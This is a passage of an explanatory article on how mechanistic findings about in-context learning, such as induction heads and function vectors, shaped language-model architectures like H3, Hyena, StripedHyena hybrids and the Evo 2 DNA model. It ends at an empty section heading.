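# How mechanistic accounts of in-context learning have affected what language models can do

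## In-context learning and the mechanisms found for it

A language model predicts the next token of a text, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine its predictions, and these stay fixed in ordinary use. The model's output still depends heavily on the prompt. Given "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", a capable model continues with "Cairo" without being told to name capitals. In-context learning is the use of information or examples in the prompt to do better on what follows, without changing the weights. It drew wide attention with OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020, because people could now give a model a new task by writing a few examples instead of retraining it.

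Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal computations behind a network's behavior, have since looked for the parts of a model that perform in-context learning. Their best-known discovery is the induction head, a small copying mechanism. Barez, Wu and colleagues use it as a case study in three chapters of their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026).

### Two meanings of the term

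People measure in-context learning in two ways, and much of the dispute over its mechanism comes from mixing them up.

One measure of in-context learning is how a model's loss changes with a token's position in the text. The loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, so lower is better. Averaged over many texts, loss falls at later positions because the model has already seen names and phrases that are likely to recur. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, used the fall in loss between the 50th and the 500th token as their score. In almost all the models they trained at Anthropic, the fall was roughly 0.4 nats, which means the models gave the 500th token about 1.5 times the probability they gave the 50th, on a geometric average.

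The other measure is the share of new queries that the model answers correctly, and how that share rises as demonstrations are added to the prompt. A demonstration is a worked input-output example. A few-shot prompt has several demonstrations, and a zero-shot prompt has none.

A model could have one without the other. It can lower its loss at position 500 by copying a surname that recurs through a novel, but it can't produce "Cairo" by copying, because the word appears nowhere in the prompt above. Oddly, Olsson and colleagues also found nearly the same loss score, about 0.4 nats, for a two-layer model and one with 13 billion parameters, because the larger models gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens, well before the measurement starts.

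### Attention and the induction head

Most language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token position and updates it layer by layer. Interpretability researchers call this vector the residual stream. Much of the network processes each position separately, and only attention heads move information from earlier positions to later ones.

For each position a head computes three short vectors by multiplying the residual stream with learned matrices. The query describes the kind of position to read from. The key describes the position itself for the purpose of matching, and the value holds the content that a match passes on. The weight that position i places on position j is

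a(i, j) = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d)

where d is the length of the query and key vectors and the sum runs over all positions m up to i. The head then adds Σⱼ a(i, j) W vⱼ to the stream at position i, W being one more learned matrix. Queries and keys thus settle where a head reads, and values settle what it brings back. An induction head depends on that separation.

In the string A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C, each letter is paired with the digit after it, and the right continuation is 3, because 3 followed C the last time. This is a small case of associative recall, a test in which a model reads key-value pairs and must return the value for a given key. The keys and values here are tokens in the text, not the attention vectors of the same name. A single ordinary attention head cannot solve the task, because it scores a pair of positions from the contents of those two positions only. When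 it compares the final C with the 3 at position 4, it does not use the C at position 3, so it cannot tell that this 3 followed a C.

The known solution uses two heads in different layers. In the earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one just before and writes down which token it found there:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
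| Token | A | 2 | C | 3 | F | 9 | D | 1 | C |
| Previous token, as written by the earlier head | – | A | 2 | C | 3 | F | 9 | D | 1 |

Position 4 now holds both its own token, 3, and the note "the previous token was C". In the later layer, the induction head at position 9 forms its query from the current token, C, and its keys from the notes. The query matches only the key at position 4. Position 3 also holds a C, but its note records 2 as the previous token. The value comes from the token at position 4, not from the note, so the head copies the 3 to position 9, which raises the model's score for 3 as the next token.

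The rule doesn't refer to particular tokens, so it works on strings the model has never seen. Researchers use this to find induction heads by feeding a trained model a random sequence twice and measuring how much attention each head pays, during the repeat, to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence. Olsson and colleagues define induction heads by this behavior and by copying, not by their wiring, so heads with different wiring can qualify. In GPT-2, they saw signs of heads that find the position of the earlier occurrence and attend to the next position.

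### From small models to large ones

Induction heads became famous when Olsson and colleagues proposed that they do much more than copy, and that by matching similar tokens as well as identical ones, they might carry out most of the in-context learning in large models. In the team's 13-billion-parameter model, one head that copied random strings also attended to the matching word when the same sentence appeared in another language. Another head, given lines of invented text that followed different templates, put about 65 percent of its attention on earlier lines with the same template.

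For wider evidence, they followed 34 transformers through training. Induction heads appeared in a narrow window early in training, roughly between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, and the in-context score jumped from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 over the same period. One-layer models, which cannot form induction heads, showed no such jump unless the researchers altered the layer so that it could perform induction on its own.

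The causal tests were ablations, in which researchers disable a component and measure what the model loses. In small models built only from attention layers, disabling the induction heads removed almost all the measured in-context learning. Small models that also had feed-forward layers lost a good deal too, though Olsson and colleagues treat that result as only suggestive evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning in those models. They had no ablations for the full-scale models. The evidence there was that induction heads formed at the same time as in-context learning improved, but because nearly all the models saw the same data in the same order, some other change could have occurred at the same point in training. They rated their evidence for the large-model claim as medium and correlational, a caution that others often omit when citing the work.

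Later experiments have supplied some of the missing causal evidence, at least for copying. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) describes a test in which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had to recall a list in order. The intact model moved on to the correct next item with probability 0.98. This fell to 0.28 with 50 induction heads disabled, but only to 0.90 with 50 random heads disabled. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Wang (2026) used the weights alone to work out which components can read what others write, and so identified a two-dimensional subspace of the residual stream. Deleting this subspace removed 82 to 96 percent of the induction ability in six models with up to 6.9 billion parameters.

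So copying from context does rest on induction heads well beyond toy scale. Whether learning a task from demonstrations rests on them too is another matter, and here a second line of work comes in. (Retrieval heads, which copy relevant information from far back in a long context, have a separate literature.)

### Function vectors and task vectors

In 2023, two research groups found that a model given a few-shot prompt builds an internal summary of the task, and that researchers can extract this summary and use it in other prompts.

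Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, started by asking which heads carry the task. They ran a model on many few-shot prompts for one task, antonyms for instance, and recorded the mean output of every head at the final token. Next they spoiled the prompts by shuffling the answers among the demonstrations, so that the examples no longer showed a consistent rule. Into these spoiled runs they put back the mean output of one head at a time and measured how far the probability of the right answer recovered. Averaged over tasks, the recovery gives each head a score. In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters and 448 heads, they kept the top ten. The function vector for task t is the sum of those heads' mean outputs,

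v(t) = Σₕ ā(h, t)

where h runs over the selected heads. To use it, one adds v(t) to the residual stream at the last token of a new prompt, about a third of the way up through the layers.

The vector raised GPT-J's zero-shot accuracy on six simple tasks from 5.5 to 57.5 percent, and that of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 from 8.2 to 83.8 percent. When the prompt contained shuffled demonstrations, it raised GPT-J's accuracy from 39.1 to 90.8 percent. It also worked in ordinary prose. After 'The word "x", means', GPT-J produced an antonym 55 percent of the time with the antonym vector and 1.5 percent of the time without it.

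Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, skipped the search for heads and took the whole hidden state. Their prompts look like "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →". The state at the last arrow might already contain the answer for corn, which would spoil the test, so they ended the prompt with a dummy query, "Plum →", and saved the state at that arrow in a middle layer. Then they ran the model on "Corn →" alone and overwrote the arrow's state, at the same layer, with the saved one. (The term "task vector" already had another use, for a difference between two sets of weights. Hendel and colleagues borrowed it knowingly.)

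Across seven models and 18 tasks with one-token answers, the procedure kept around 80 to 90 percent of few-shot accuracy, while the query alone gave 10 to 20 percent. Another test paired a prompt for one task with a vector for a different one. When the demonstrations showed "next letter" and the vector placed in the hidden state was for "to uppercase", the model followed the vector on 77 percent of queries. When the demonstrations showed the past tense of verbs and the vector was for the gerund, the model followed the vector on 95 percent.

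A bare "Corn →" doesn't specify the task, so a low score on it reflects a missing instruction more than a missing ability. Comparing the vectors with the demonstrations themselves is a better test of ability, and both kinds of vector score lower than the demonstrations. Todd and colleagues counted only queries that the model already answered correctly with ten demonstrations, so GPT-J with a function vector and no examples failed on about two in five queries that it had answered correctly with ordinary prompting.

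More recent experiments suggest that the summary, or function vector, does not contain the whole skill by itself. Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, studied Gemma 2-2B on the artificial task of completing a three-token pattern of the form ABA or ABB. The heads that mattered with ten examples were largely those that already mattered with one, when accuracy was still 17 percent, but their contributions grew by up to a factor of eight. With no examples in the prompt, adding a function vector raised accuracy on the ABA rule from 1 to 86 percent. When Wessel disabled nine later heads that fetch the answer token, accuracy with the same vector reached only 13 percent. On this account, the vector activates mechanisms that training had already put in the weights, as do the demonstrations it replaces. The task is close to copying, so this may not hold for more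 complex tasks.

Function vectors also depend on the prompt's format, not just the concept. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, extracted function vectors for the same relation from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts and found them nearly orthogonal. In one example, with the query "salty", an antonym vector from open-ended English prompts raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points, while one from multiple-choice prompts mostly raised the probability of an opening bracket. Anyone who reuses a stored vector therefore has to match the format as well as the task.

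### Which heads drive few-shot learning

By 2024 there were two candidate mechanisms, induction heads and function-vector heads, each with its own supporters and tests. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared them in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They scored every attention head for induction and for its contribution to function vectors, then took the top 2 percent on each list. These top heads barely overlapped, and in seven of the models there was no overlap. But the two scores were correlated, with a typical function-vector head ranking around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and vice versa.

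That correlation can mislead ablation studies. When Yin and Steinhardt disabled the top induction heads, few-shot accuracy fell by more than when they disabled random heads, much as earlier researchers had reported. They then repeated the test for induction heads and function-vector heads with what they call exclusion, sparing any head that also ranked in the top 2 percent for the other type. In models above a billion parameters, disabling induction heads now reduced accuracy hardly more than disabling random heads. Disabling function-vector heads still reduced it substantially, and the gap between the two types widened with model size. In the smallest model, the two types mattered about equally.

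The result reversed on the loss-by-position score. In models above 345 million parameters, disabling induction heads hurt more, though less clearly as the models grew. This explains much of the disagreement with Olsson and colleagues, who had used that score.

The exclusion method assigns heads that do both jobs to neither group. Such heads are few, but the experiment cannot show what they contribute. Yin and Steinhardt also followed heads through training. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had started out with high induction scores, but no induction heads were seen to start out with high function-vector scores. Yin and Steinhardt conjectured that induction serves as a stepping stone to the more abstract function-vector mechanism.

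Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested that idea by changing how a billion-parameter model was trained. They left out of the loss every token that an induction head could have predicted, 31.7 percent of the total. The model became poor at repeating random strings, and one head in 128 reached a high induction score, compared with 12 in the ordinary model. Yet on 34 tasks whose answers cannot in general be copied, it scored 19.5 percent against the ordinary model's 20.6. When the researchers also removed demonstrations that happened to contain the right answer, it scored 22.1 percent against 15.1. Function-vector heads still formed. Some induction remained, and accuracies near 20 percent limit what the comparison can show, but a strong burst of induction heads no longer appears necessary for learning from examples.

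Two papers from 2026 qualify earlier findings by showing that the importance of induction heads depends partly on how a model is built and seems to depend on its training data too. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) compared an ordinary 3-billion-parameter model with one that started shallow and grew by duplicating its layers, and another that runs the same block of layers twice. Disabling induction heads reduced few-shot accuracy more in the two unusual models than in the ordinary one, while function-vector heads stayed important. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a fixed set of random processes. The networks formed induction heads when the set contained many processes, but when it contained few,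 they memorized the processes and used a kind of task vector to identify which one had produced the sequence.

Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, examined candidate function-vector heads in three Pythia models on invented classification rules and found that some push toward the right answer and others push against it. Disabling the opposing heads raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points in all six settings. In one setting, disabling both groups together left the average preference for the right answer almost unchanged, so counting heads or measuring their net effect can hide their opposing effects. The gains were small, with the largest raising a model's accuracy from 54.6 to 61.4 percent on a question with two possible answers. A head that opposes the right answer on one task may also support it on another.

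### Four questions for each application

Whether these accounts are correct is separate from whether they have changed what language models can do. Four questions need answers for any design that people trace back to them.

One way to judge whether the account influenced a design is to check whether the designers credit it. A passing citation in an introduction is weak evidence, but a statement that a particular finding led to a particular choice is much stronger.

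Few-shot prompting was in wide use before anyone had described an induction head, so designers can make some progress by observing behavior alone, and more through trial and error. A mechanistic account deserves credit for a design when it pointed to something that the behavior did not.

A method's gain should be measured against a matched baseline. For a new architecture, the baseline is a rival model with the same training data, size and computing budget. For an intervention on attention heads, it is the same intervention on randomly chosen heads. For a stored vector, it is a prompt with the demonstrations that the vector replaces, not an empty prompt.

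Is the result in use, in models or tools that people rely on?

The third question has two kinds of answer, one about ability and one about efficiency. A task vector that preserves 85 percent of few-shot accuracy makes the model slightly worse at the task, but it also removes the demonstrations from the prompt, which saves memory and time. This is a gain in efficiency, not ability, though a large enough saving can make a task practical that previously took too much memory or time.

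## H3 and Hyena: attention-free layers designed to pass an induction test

People who say that interpretability has made language models more capable usually point to H3 and Hyena, two layers meant to replace attention and use less compute. Researchers at Stanford and several partner institutions designed them in 2022 and 2023, using tests from the work on induction heads to decide what the layers had to be able to do.

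### The cost of attention

Attention takes a lot of computation on long inputs because it computes a score between each position and every earlier one. A prompt of 1,000 tokens needs about half a million scores per head, and one ten times as long needs about 50 million, a hundred times as many. To generate each new token, the model also reads the keys and values of all earlier tokens from the KV cache, which grows with the text.

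A state space model avoids both costs by compressing the past into a state x of fixed size. At step i it takes in the input uᵢ and computes

xᵢ = A xᵢ₋₁ + B uᵢ
yᵢ = C xᵢ + D uᵢ

where A, B, C and D are learned matrices that stay the same at every step. To generate a token, the model needs only the current state. In training, where the whole text is available at once, the same computation becomes a convolution: a weighted sum in which the weight on an earlier input depends only on how far back it lies. A fast Fourier transform can compute it for N tokens in time proportional to N log N, where attention takes N².

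By 2022 such models did very well on audio and time series but trailed transformers on text, often by several points of perplexity. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so a model with a perplexity of 20 is as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 20 tokens.

### What H3 took from the induction-head work

In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) used two toy tasks to find out what attention could do on text that state space models could not. In the induction head task, a special marker appears somewhere in a sequence of 30 tokens and again at the end, and the model must produce the token that followed it the first time. The other task was associative recall, with one key to look up. They chose these tasks because Olsson and colleagues had argued that such abilities account for most of a transformer's in-context learning.

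"Hungry Hungry Hippos" reports training two-layer models that differed only in the layer being tested. The layers included two existing state space designs, S4D and Gated State Spaces, the second made specifically for language.

| Accuracy (%) | Induction head task | Associative recall |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5.0 | 25.0 |
| S4D | 35.6 | 86.0 |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8 | 78.0 |
| H3 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
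| Attention | 100.0 | 100.0 |

From the failures of the older layers Fu and colleagues inferred two missing abilities: storing a token because of what came just before it, and comparing tokens that lie far apart. H3 supplies both. Like attention, it multiplies its input by learned matrices to get Q, K and V. It then computes

output = Q ⊙ SSM_diag(SSM_shift(K) ⊙ V)

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors number by number. SSM_shift is a state space model whose state is a list of the most recent inputs, pushed down one place at each step, so it can give each position the K of the position before. In SSM_diag the matrix A is diagonal, which lets each number in the state persist by itself for the rest of the text.

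The appendix to the H3 paper gives hand-chosen weights for solving problems like "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1 a", where the answer is 2. Each key has its own head. In the head for "a", K and Q are 1 where the current token is "a" and 0 elsewhere, and V carries the digit (as a binary code in the original).

| Token | a | 2 | c | 4 | b | 3 | d | 1 | a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
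| SSM_shift(K) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| V | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| SSM_shift(K) ⊙ V | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SSM_diag of that | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Q | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Output | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The shifted K is 1 only where the previous token was "a", so only the 2 passes to SSM_diag, which keeps a running total of its inputs. When "a" appears again, Q passes that total to the output. The heads for b, c and d do the same with their own digits, but their Q is 0 at the last position, so they contribute nothing.

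This is close to the induction circuit. The shift does the job of the previous-token head, and the final multiplication by Q does the matching. Fu and colleagues also wrote out the two-layer attention solution, crediting Olsson and colleagues for the construction, and remarked that its first layer approximates a shift matrix. They acknowledge the debt in plain terms: work on the mechanisms of transformers "informed the design of H3". (The paper later set off a debate on an online forum about whether researchers should publish such findings at all.)

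H3 also drew on work outside interpretability. Its formula takes its overall form from linear attention, an older approach that drops the exponential from attention so that a running total of key-value products can replace the full table of scores. H3 puts a state space model in two places in that formula. Work on associative recall is older still. Hopfield designed networks for it in 1982, and by 2014 other researchers were testing recurrent networks on nearly the same toy task. The induction-head work added a reason to think that recall mattered for language models in particular, and a method of shifting first and then matching.

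### How much the new layer gained

Fu and colleagues also tested H3 on real text, training models of about 125 million parameters on 50 billion tokens of OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, with the same training settings. The transformer reached a perplexity of 20.6 and H3 reached 21.0, while S4D and Gated State Spaces did much worse, at 24.9 and 24.0. H3 closed most of the gap with the transformer without any attention, which is the best evidence that the toy tasks tested an ability that matters for modeling real text.

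A hybrid H3 model, with two attention layers among its twelve, drew more notice. It reached a perplexity of 19.6, a full point better than the transformer. But Gated State Spaces, which had scored barely above chance on the induction test, reached 19.8 with two attention layers. That is 0.8 of the 1.0-point improvement, so most of the hybrid's advantage did not depend on H3. Once a model has a little attention, it seems to matter much less whether its other layers can do recall.

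The larger models were all hybrids. At 2.7 billion parameters, the H3 hybrid had a perplexity of 5.4 on the Pile, a large open collection of text, compared with 5.7 for GPT-Neo, an open transformer of the same size. On SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, it averaged 55.5 percent with three demonstrations, and GPT-Neo averaged 51.9 percent. A 1.3-billion-parameter hybrid generated text up to 2.4 times as fast as a comparable transformer. The quality comparisons are less controlled than the OpenWebText one because others had already trained and released the transformers.

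The results in the appendix for a 125-million-parameter H3 model with no attention are poor. With three demonstrations, it averaged 43.9 percent on SuperGLUE, against 47.2 for GPT-Neo and 53.7 for the hybrid. Many scores at this size are near chance, so the averages don't mean much. ReCoRD, in which the model reads a news passage and fills in a missing name from it, is more informative. The H3 model scored 15.8 percent on it, against 39.6 for GPT-Neo and 55.0 for the hybrid, even though the H3 layer had a perfect score on the induction test.

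### Hyena

Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023), in *Hyena Hierarchy*, set out to do without attention entirely. H3 alternates convolution and multiplication twice, and Hyena does so any number of times. It computes several projections of the input, v and x¹ to xᴺ, starts from z¹ = v, and repeats

zⁿ⁺¹ₜ = xⁿₜ · (hⁿ ∗ zⁿ)ₜ for n = 1, …, N

where ∗ is convolution and hⁿ is a learned filter, the list of weights for each distance. The last z is the output. With N = 2 and filters that come from state space models, this is H3, and with N = 1 it is Gated State Spaces. Hyena's own filters come from a small neural network that takes a distance and returns a weight, so a filter can be as long as the text without needing more parameters.

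Interpretability research shaped Hyena's tests but contributed little to its design. Poli and colleagues credit it prominently in the paper's introduction, where they describe their test tasks as "grounded in recent work on mechanistic interpretability" and say that these tasks led them to three properties of attention worth copying. Attention's operation depends on the input, its parameter count does not grow with the length of the text, and it can connect tokens at any distance. Induction heads were probably not needed to find these properties, since all three are visible in the formula for attention. The idea of repeating Hyena's basic step came from fast algorithms for multiplying structured matrices, and the filters came from earlier work that used neural networks to represent signals. A single Hyena layer can solve associative recall, but its designers left it to future work to find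 out how.

Poli and colleagues made the recall test harder by lengthening the sequences and enlarging the vocabulary. On sequences of 2,048 tokens, H3's accuracy was 92 percent with 10 possible tokens, 60 percent with 20 and 13 percent with 30. Hyena scored 100, 100 and 98, and a transformer 100, 100 and 92. This ranking matched how well the same designs predicted real text after 5 billion tokens of training, where Hyena and the transformer tied and H3 was behind. On sequences of 131,000 tokens, Hyena still scored 97.2 percent and H3 scored 0.6. The transformer scored only 32.4 percent at 30,000 tokens, but that is not a fair measure of attention, because all the models trained on just 2,000 examples and Poli and colleagues note that transformers struggle to find the general solution with so few.

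On the Pile, a 355-million-parameter Hyena model reached a perplexity of 9.2 after 15 billion tokens, compared with 9.1 for a GPT-style transformer of the same size. Hyena needed 18 percent fewer arithmetic operations, but it was not faster at the training sequence length of about 2,000 tokens, because graphics processors run convolutions less efficiently than attention. It overtook a well-optimized version of attention at a sequence length somewhere between 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, and was a hundred times as fast at 64,000.

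Hyena also passes its projections through a short convolution over three neighboring tokens. Designers of later layers adopted this convolution. Other researchers retested H3 and Hyena in 2025.

### The gap that the tests had missed

Within a year, a team that included Poli and two of H3's designers had found a serious weakness in both layers. In *Zoology*, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) trained 17 models of five kinds, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on the same data. Their transformers followed the design of Meta's Llama models, a strong baseline, and they trained the attention-free models with the same recipe. Hyena no longer matched attention in this comparison. Among the models with around 150 million parameters, attention reached a perplexity of 11.01 on the Pile, compared with 11.60 for Hyena and 12.06 for H3, although the attention model was the smallest of the three.

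To find where the difference lay, they sorted the tokens of the test text. A token counted as recall if it completed a pair of adjacent tokens that had already occurred in the same text, as when "Hakuna" appears a second time and the model should continue with "Matata". They left out pairs that occurred more than 1,250 times in the training data, such as "of the", because a model can know those by heart. Recall tokens made up 6.4 percent of the total. The share of the gap that they explain is

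share = (ΔL_recall × n_recall) / (ΔL_all × n_all)

where ΔL is the difference in average loss between the two models and n the number of tokens. On average over the attention-free designs it came to 82 percent. For H3 in the same size group, the loss on recall tokens was 1.91 against 0.77 for attention. On all the other tokens it was 2.53 against 2.52, practically a tie.

Hyena was worse at recall than a transformer even with twenty times as many parameters. On recall tokens, a Hyena model with 1.4 billion parameters had a perplexity of 3.43, compared with 2.41 for a transformer with 70 million.

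Sorting tokens this way relies only on a network's behavior, not its internals, so someone who had never heard of induction heads could have done it. But the induction-head work made repeated pairs an obvious thing to examine, and Arora and colleagues cite it for the link between recall and in-context learning.

Layers with perfect scores on associative recall had failed at it in practice because the old test was easier than ordinary prose. It had one query per sequence, always at the end, and used fewer than 50 different tokens. The model's internal vectors had more dimensions than that, so each token could have its own dimension, much as each key had its own head in the H3 example. In ordinary prose, the model has to look things up repeatedly, at unpredictable positions, with a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens. Poli and colleagues had begun to test the effect of vocabulary size,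 but only up to 40 tokens.

Arora and colleagues therefore proposed multi-query associative recall, in which the model reads its pairs and then answers several queries in one pass:

A 4 B 3 C 6 F 1 E 2 → A ? C ? F ? E ? B ?

The answers are 4, 6, 1, 2 and 3. With the answer slots counted, the two A's are 10 positions apart, the two C's 8 and the two B's 16. Attention handles this easily because it computes its weights from the tokens and can look back a different distance each time. A convolution's weights for each distance are fixed in training. It can cover many distances at once, but keeping the results separate takes more room in the vectors.

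The experiments confirmed this. With a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, two-layer attention models solved the task at every length from 64 to 512 tokens using vectors of 64 numbers. H3, Hyena and a third design, RWKV, passed 90 percent accuracy only when their vectors had at least as many numbers as the sequence had tokens. Having to widen a layer as the text gets longer removes much of the reduction in computation that was the reason for replacing attention.

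### Putting some attention back

If a convolutional model lacks only recall, it should need attention only at the tokens that require recall. Arora and colleagues tested this by adding three attention layers to a simplified convolutional model and varying the tokens at which those layers were active. The perplexities below are for the smaller of two model sizes.

| Model | All tokens | Recall tokens |
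|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 11.01 | 2.16 |
| Convolution only | 12.90 | 8.68 |
| With attention at random tokens | 12.13 | 5.33 |
| With attention at tokens seen earlier in the text | 11.06 | 2.70 |
| With attention where a learned rule selects | 11.06 | 3.20 |
| With attention at all tokens | 9.57 | 2.01 |

Attention at previously seen tokens lowered perplexity from 12.90 to 11.06, closing 97.4 percent of the gap to 11.01. Attention at random tokens, the right control, did much worse, so the choice of tokens matters as well as the amount of attention. In the larger models, with about 360 million parameters, the same method closed about 94 percent of the gap, while attention at random tokens made the model worse than no attention.

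The 97.4 percent figure needs some qualification because the hybrids used about as much computation as the attention-only model but had roughly 30 percent more parameters. One of the two successful versions also relied on a hand-written rule that checks for exact repeats, so it would miss a synonym. The bottom row of the table weakens the case for sparse attention, because a hybrid with three ordinary attention layers, active at every position, beat the transformer by almost a point and a half. Full attention in a few layers is simpler and works better, though it takes slightly more computation, and many later hybrids use it.

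### What became of the two designs

Neither layer displaced attention in language models. H3 survives mainly as a special case of Hyena, and Hyena continued in hybrid models. *Systems and Algorithms for Convolutional Multi-Hybrid Language Models at Scale* (Ku, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025, with Poli as senior author) explains why designs of this family have struggled. Layers with a fixed-size state save computation only on very long texts, where their quality falls furthest behind attention. At the shorter lengths common in training, they are usually slower than attention. The paper also criticizes the goal H3 had set, which was to match attention at recall. Most of these layers shared that goal but still needed some attention to be competitive, so the finished models contained two kinds of layer for the same job.

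StripedHyena 2 divides the work among three kinds of Hyena layer, with filters about 7 tokens long, 128 tokens long, and as long as the whole sequence. It also has a few attention layers for precise recall over long distances. This division is based on later experiments with toy tasks, which suggested that different layers are good at different things. Researchers thus kept using small synthetic tests to design layers after they had stopped trying to make one layer pass them all.

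Genomics was the field where this work proved useful. DNA sequences are extremely long and use only four letters. Convolutions are good at recalling short runs of neighboring tokens, which suits data where a single letter carries little information. Arc Institute's *Evo*, a 7-billion-parameter model that generates DNA, was built on the first StripedHyena and had a context of 131,000 letters. For its successor, Evo 2, Ku and colleagues compared 7-billion-parameter models after 400 billion letters of training. The attention-only model had a perplexity of 3.09 and the best StripedHyena 2 layout had 2.83, while guessing evenly among the four letters would give 4. At 7 and 40 billion parameters, StripedHyena 2 also trained 1.2 to 2.9 times as fast as an optimized transformer.

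Evo 2 was trained on 9 trillion letters of DNA from all domains of life and can process a million at a time. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026), published in Nature, reports that the model predicts the effects of mutations, including variants of the breast cancer gene BRCA1, without special training for the task. According to Arc Institute's March 2026 progress report, *Evo 2*, users had downloaded the models more than 100,000 times from one major repository. Researchers had also tested 285 virus genomes designed with the model's help, and 16 of them yielded working viruses that attack bacteria.

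The same report describes an experiment in which Evo 2, a descendant of Hyena, learned from examples in its prompt and did better than ordinary language models of similar size. But the 7-billion-parameter version has five attention layers among roughly 30 convolutional ones, and the result does not show which layers are responsible for the in-context learning.

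## Hybrid models that keep some attention for recall

Many language models of 2025 and 2026 share StripedHyena's general design. Most of their layers compress earlier text into a state of fixed size, and a minority use full attention. Developers usually say they include the attention layers for recall, the ability that induction heads provide in transformers. But test scores alone can reveal poor recall, so it is harder to show that interpretability influenced these models than it was for H3.

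### Why a fixed-size state limits copying

Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, gave a short proof that no model with a fixed-size state can copy text of every length. Take a random string of L tokens from a vocabulary of D. Once the model has read the string, everything it writes depends on its state alone. If the state has M possible values, the model can give at most M different answers. There are Dᴸ possible strings, so

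probability of a correct copy ≤ M / Dᴸ

The model needs a state of roughly L log₂ D bits to be right even half the time, and that number grows with every token. Attention meets this requirement because its KV cache grows with the text.

In practice, models often operate far below this limit. A token from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries about 15.6 bits, so even 1,000 32-bit numbers have room for some 2,000 tokens, and current models have much larger states. Kimi K3, a Chinese hybrid from July 2026, has 69 layers with a fixed-size state. Each keeps 96 matrices of 128 by 128 numbers, according to *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, in the newsletter codepointer. At 16 bits per number, one such layer has room for about 1.6 million random tokens, which is more than K3's full context of a million. So the proof can't be the reason K3 keeps attention. The harder problem is storing tokens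 so that the model can retrieve each one.

The experiments in *Repeat After Me* support the same conclusion. Jelassi and colleagues trained models of about 160 million parameters to copy up to 300 random letters. Storing 300 letters takes about 1,400 bits, or 45 numbers at 32 bits each, far fewer than the state of Mamba, the best-known state space model of the time, can hold. Even so, Mamba needed about a hundred times as many training examples as a transformer. When the training strings had at most 50 letters, Mamba's accuracy dropped to zero on strings only slightly longer than that, while a transformer with a specially designed position encoding copied 1,000 letters almost perfectly.

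The transformers appear to copy by a stricter form of induction, in which they match the last several letters, find where the same run occurred before, and copy the letter that came next. Matching only one letter would usually lead to the wrong place, because every letter recurs often in a random string. In a string of L letters drawn from an alphabet of D, the chance that some run of n letters occurs twice is below L²/Dⁿ. For 300 letters, a 26-letter alphabet and runs of five, that is under 0.8 percent. To test whether a trained transformer worked this way, Jelassi and colleagues planted duplicate runs in the strings. Duplicates of up to four letters did little harm, but accuracy began to fall with duplicates of five or more.

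Mamba's weakness depended on the order of the prompt. In one task, the model read a text and then a short key, and had to return what followed that key in the text. Mamba did poorly on texts longer than those it was trained on. When the key came first, it was perfect at every length tested, because it had to store only the key and what followed it in the text.

The same weakness appeared in models pretrained on the Pile. Mamba generally had slightly lower perplexity than Pythia transformers of similar size, but the 410-million-parameter Pythia copied passages of web text better than the 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba. It was also better at finding a number in a phone book of 70 or more entries. When the researchers shuffled the words in the passages, which makes them harder to compress, the largest Mamba model failed on every passage of 300 tokens.

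Some of the gap between recurrent models and transformers on toy tasks may come from training settings. Okpekpe and Orvieto, in *Revisiting Associative Recall in Modern Recurrent Models*, found that the learning rate is critical to how well recurrent models do at associative recall, but not to how well standard transformers do. Earlier comparisons may therefore have understated what recurrent models can do.

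State space models also show induction-like behavior. In *Beyond Semantics*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) gave seven models random text in which one token kept recurring. At its last appearance, all seven, including Mamba, put extra probability on the tokens that had followed it before. A harder test used five three-token episodes with the same middle token, so only the first token indicated which third token was correct. The four transformers mostly ranked the correct token highest, as did RecurrentGemma, which combines recurrence with some attention. Mamba and a larger relative, Falcon-Mamba, were less reliable.

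### Recall tests as a design tool

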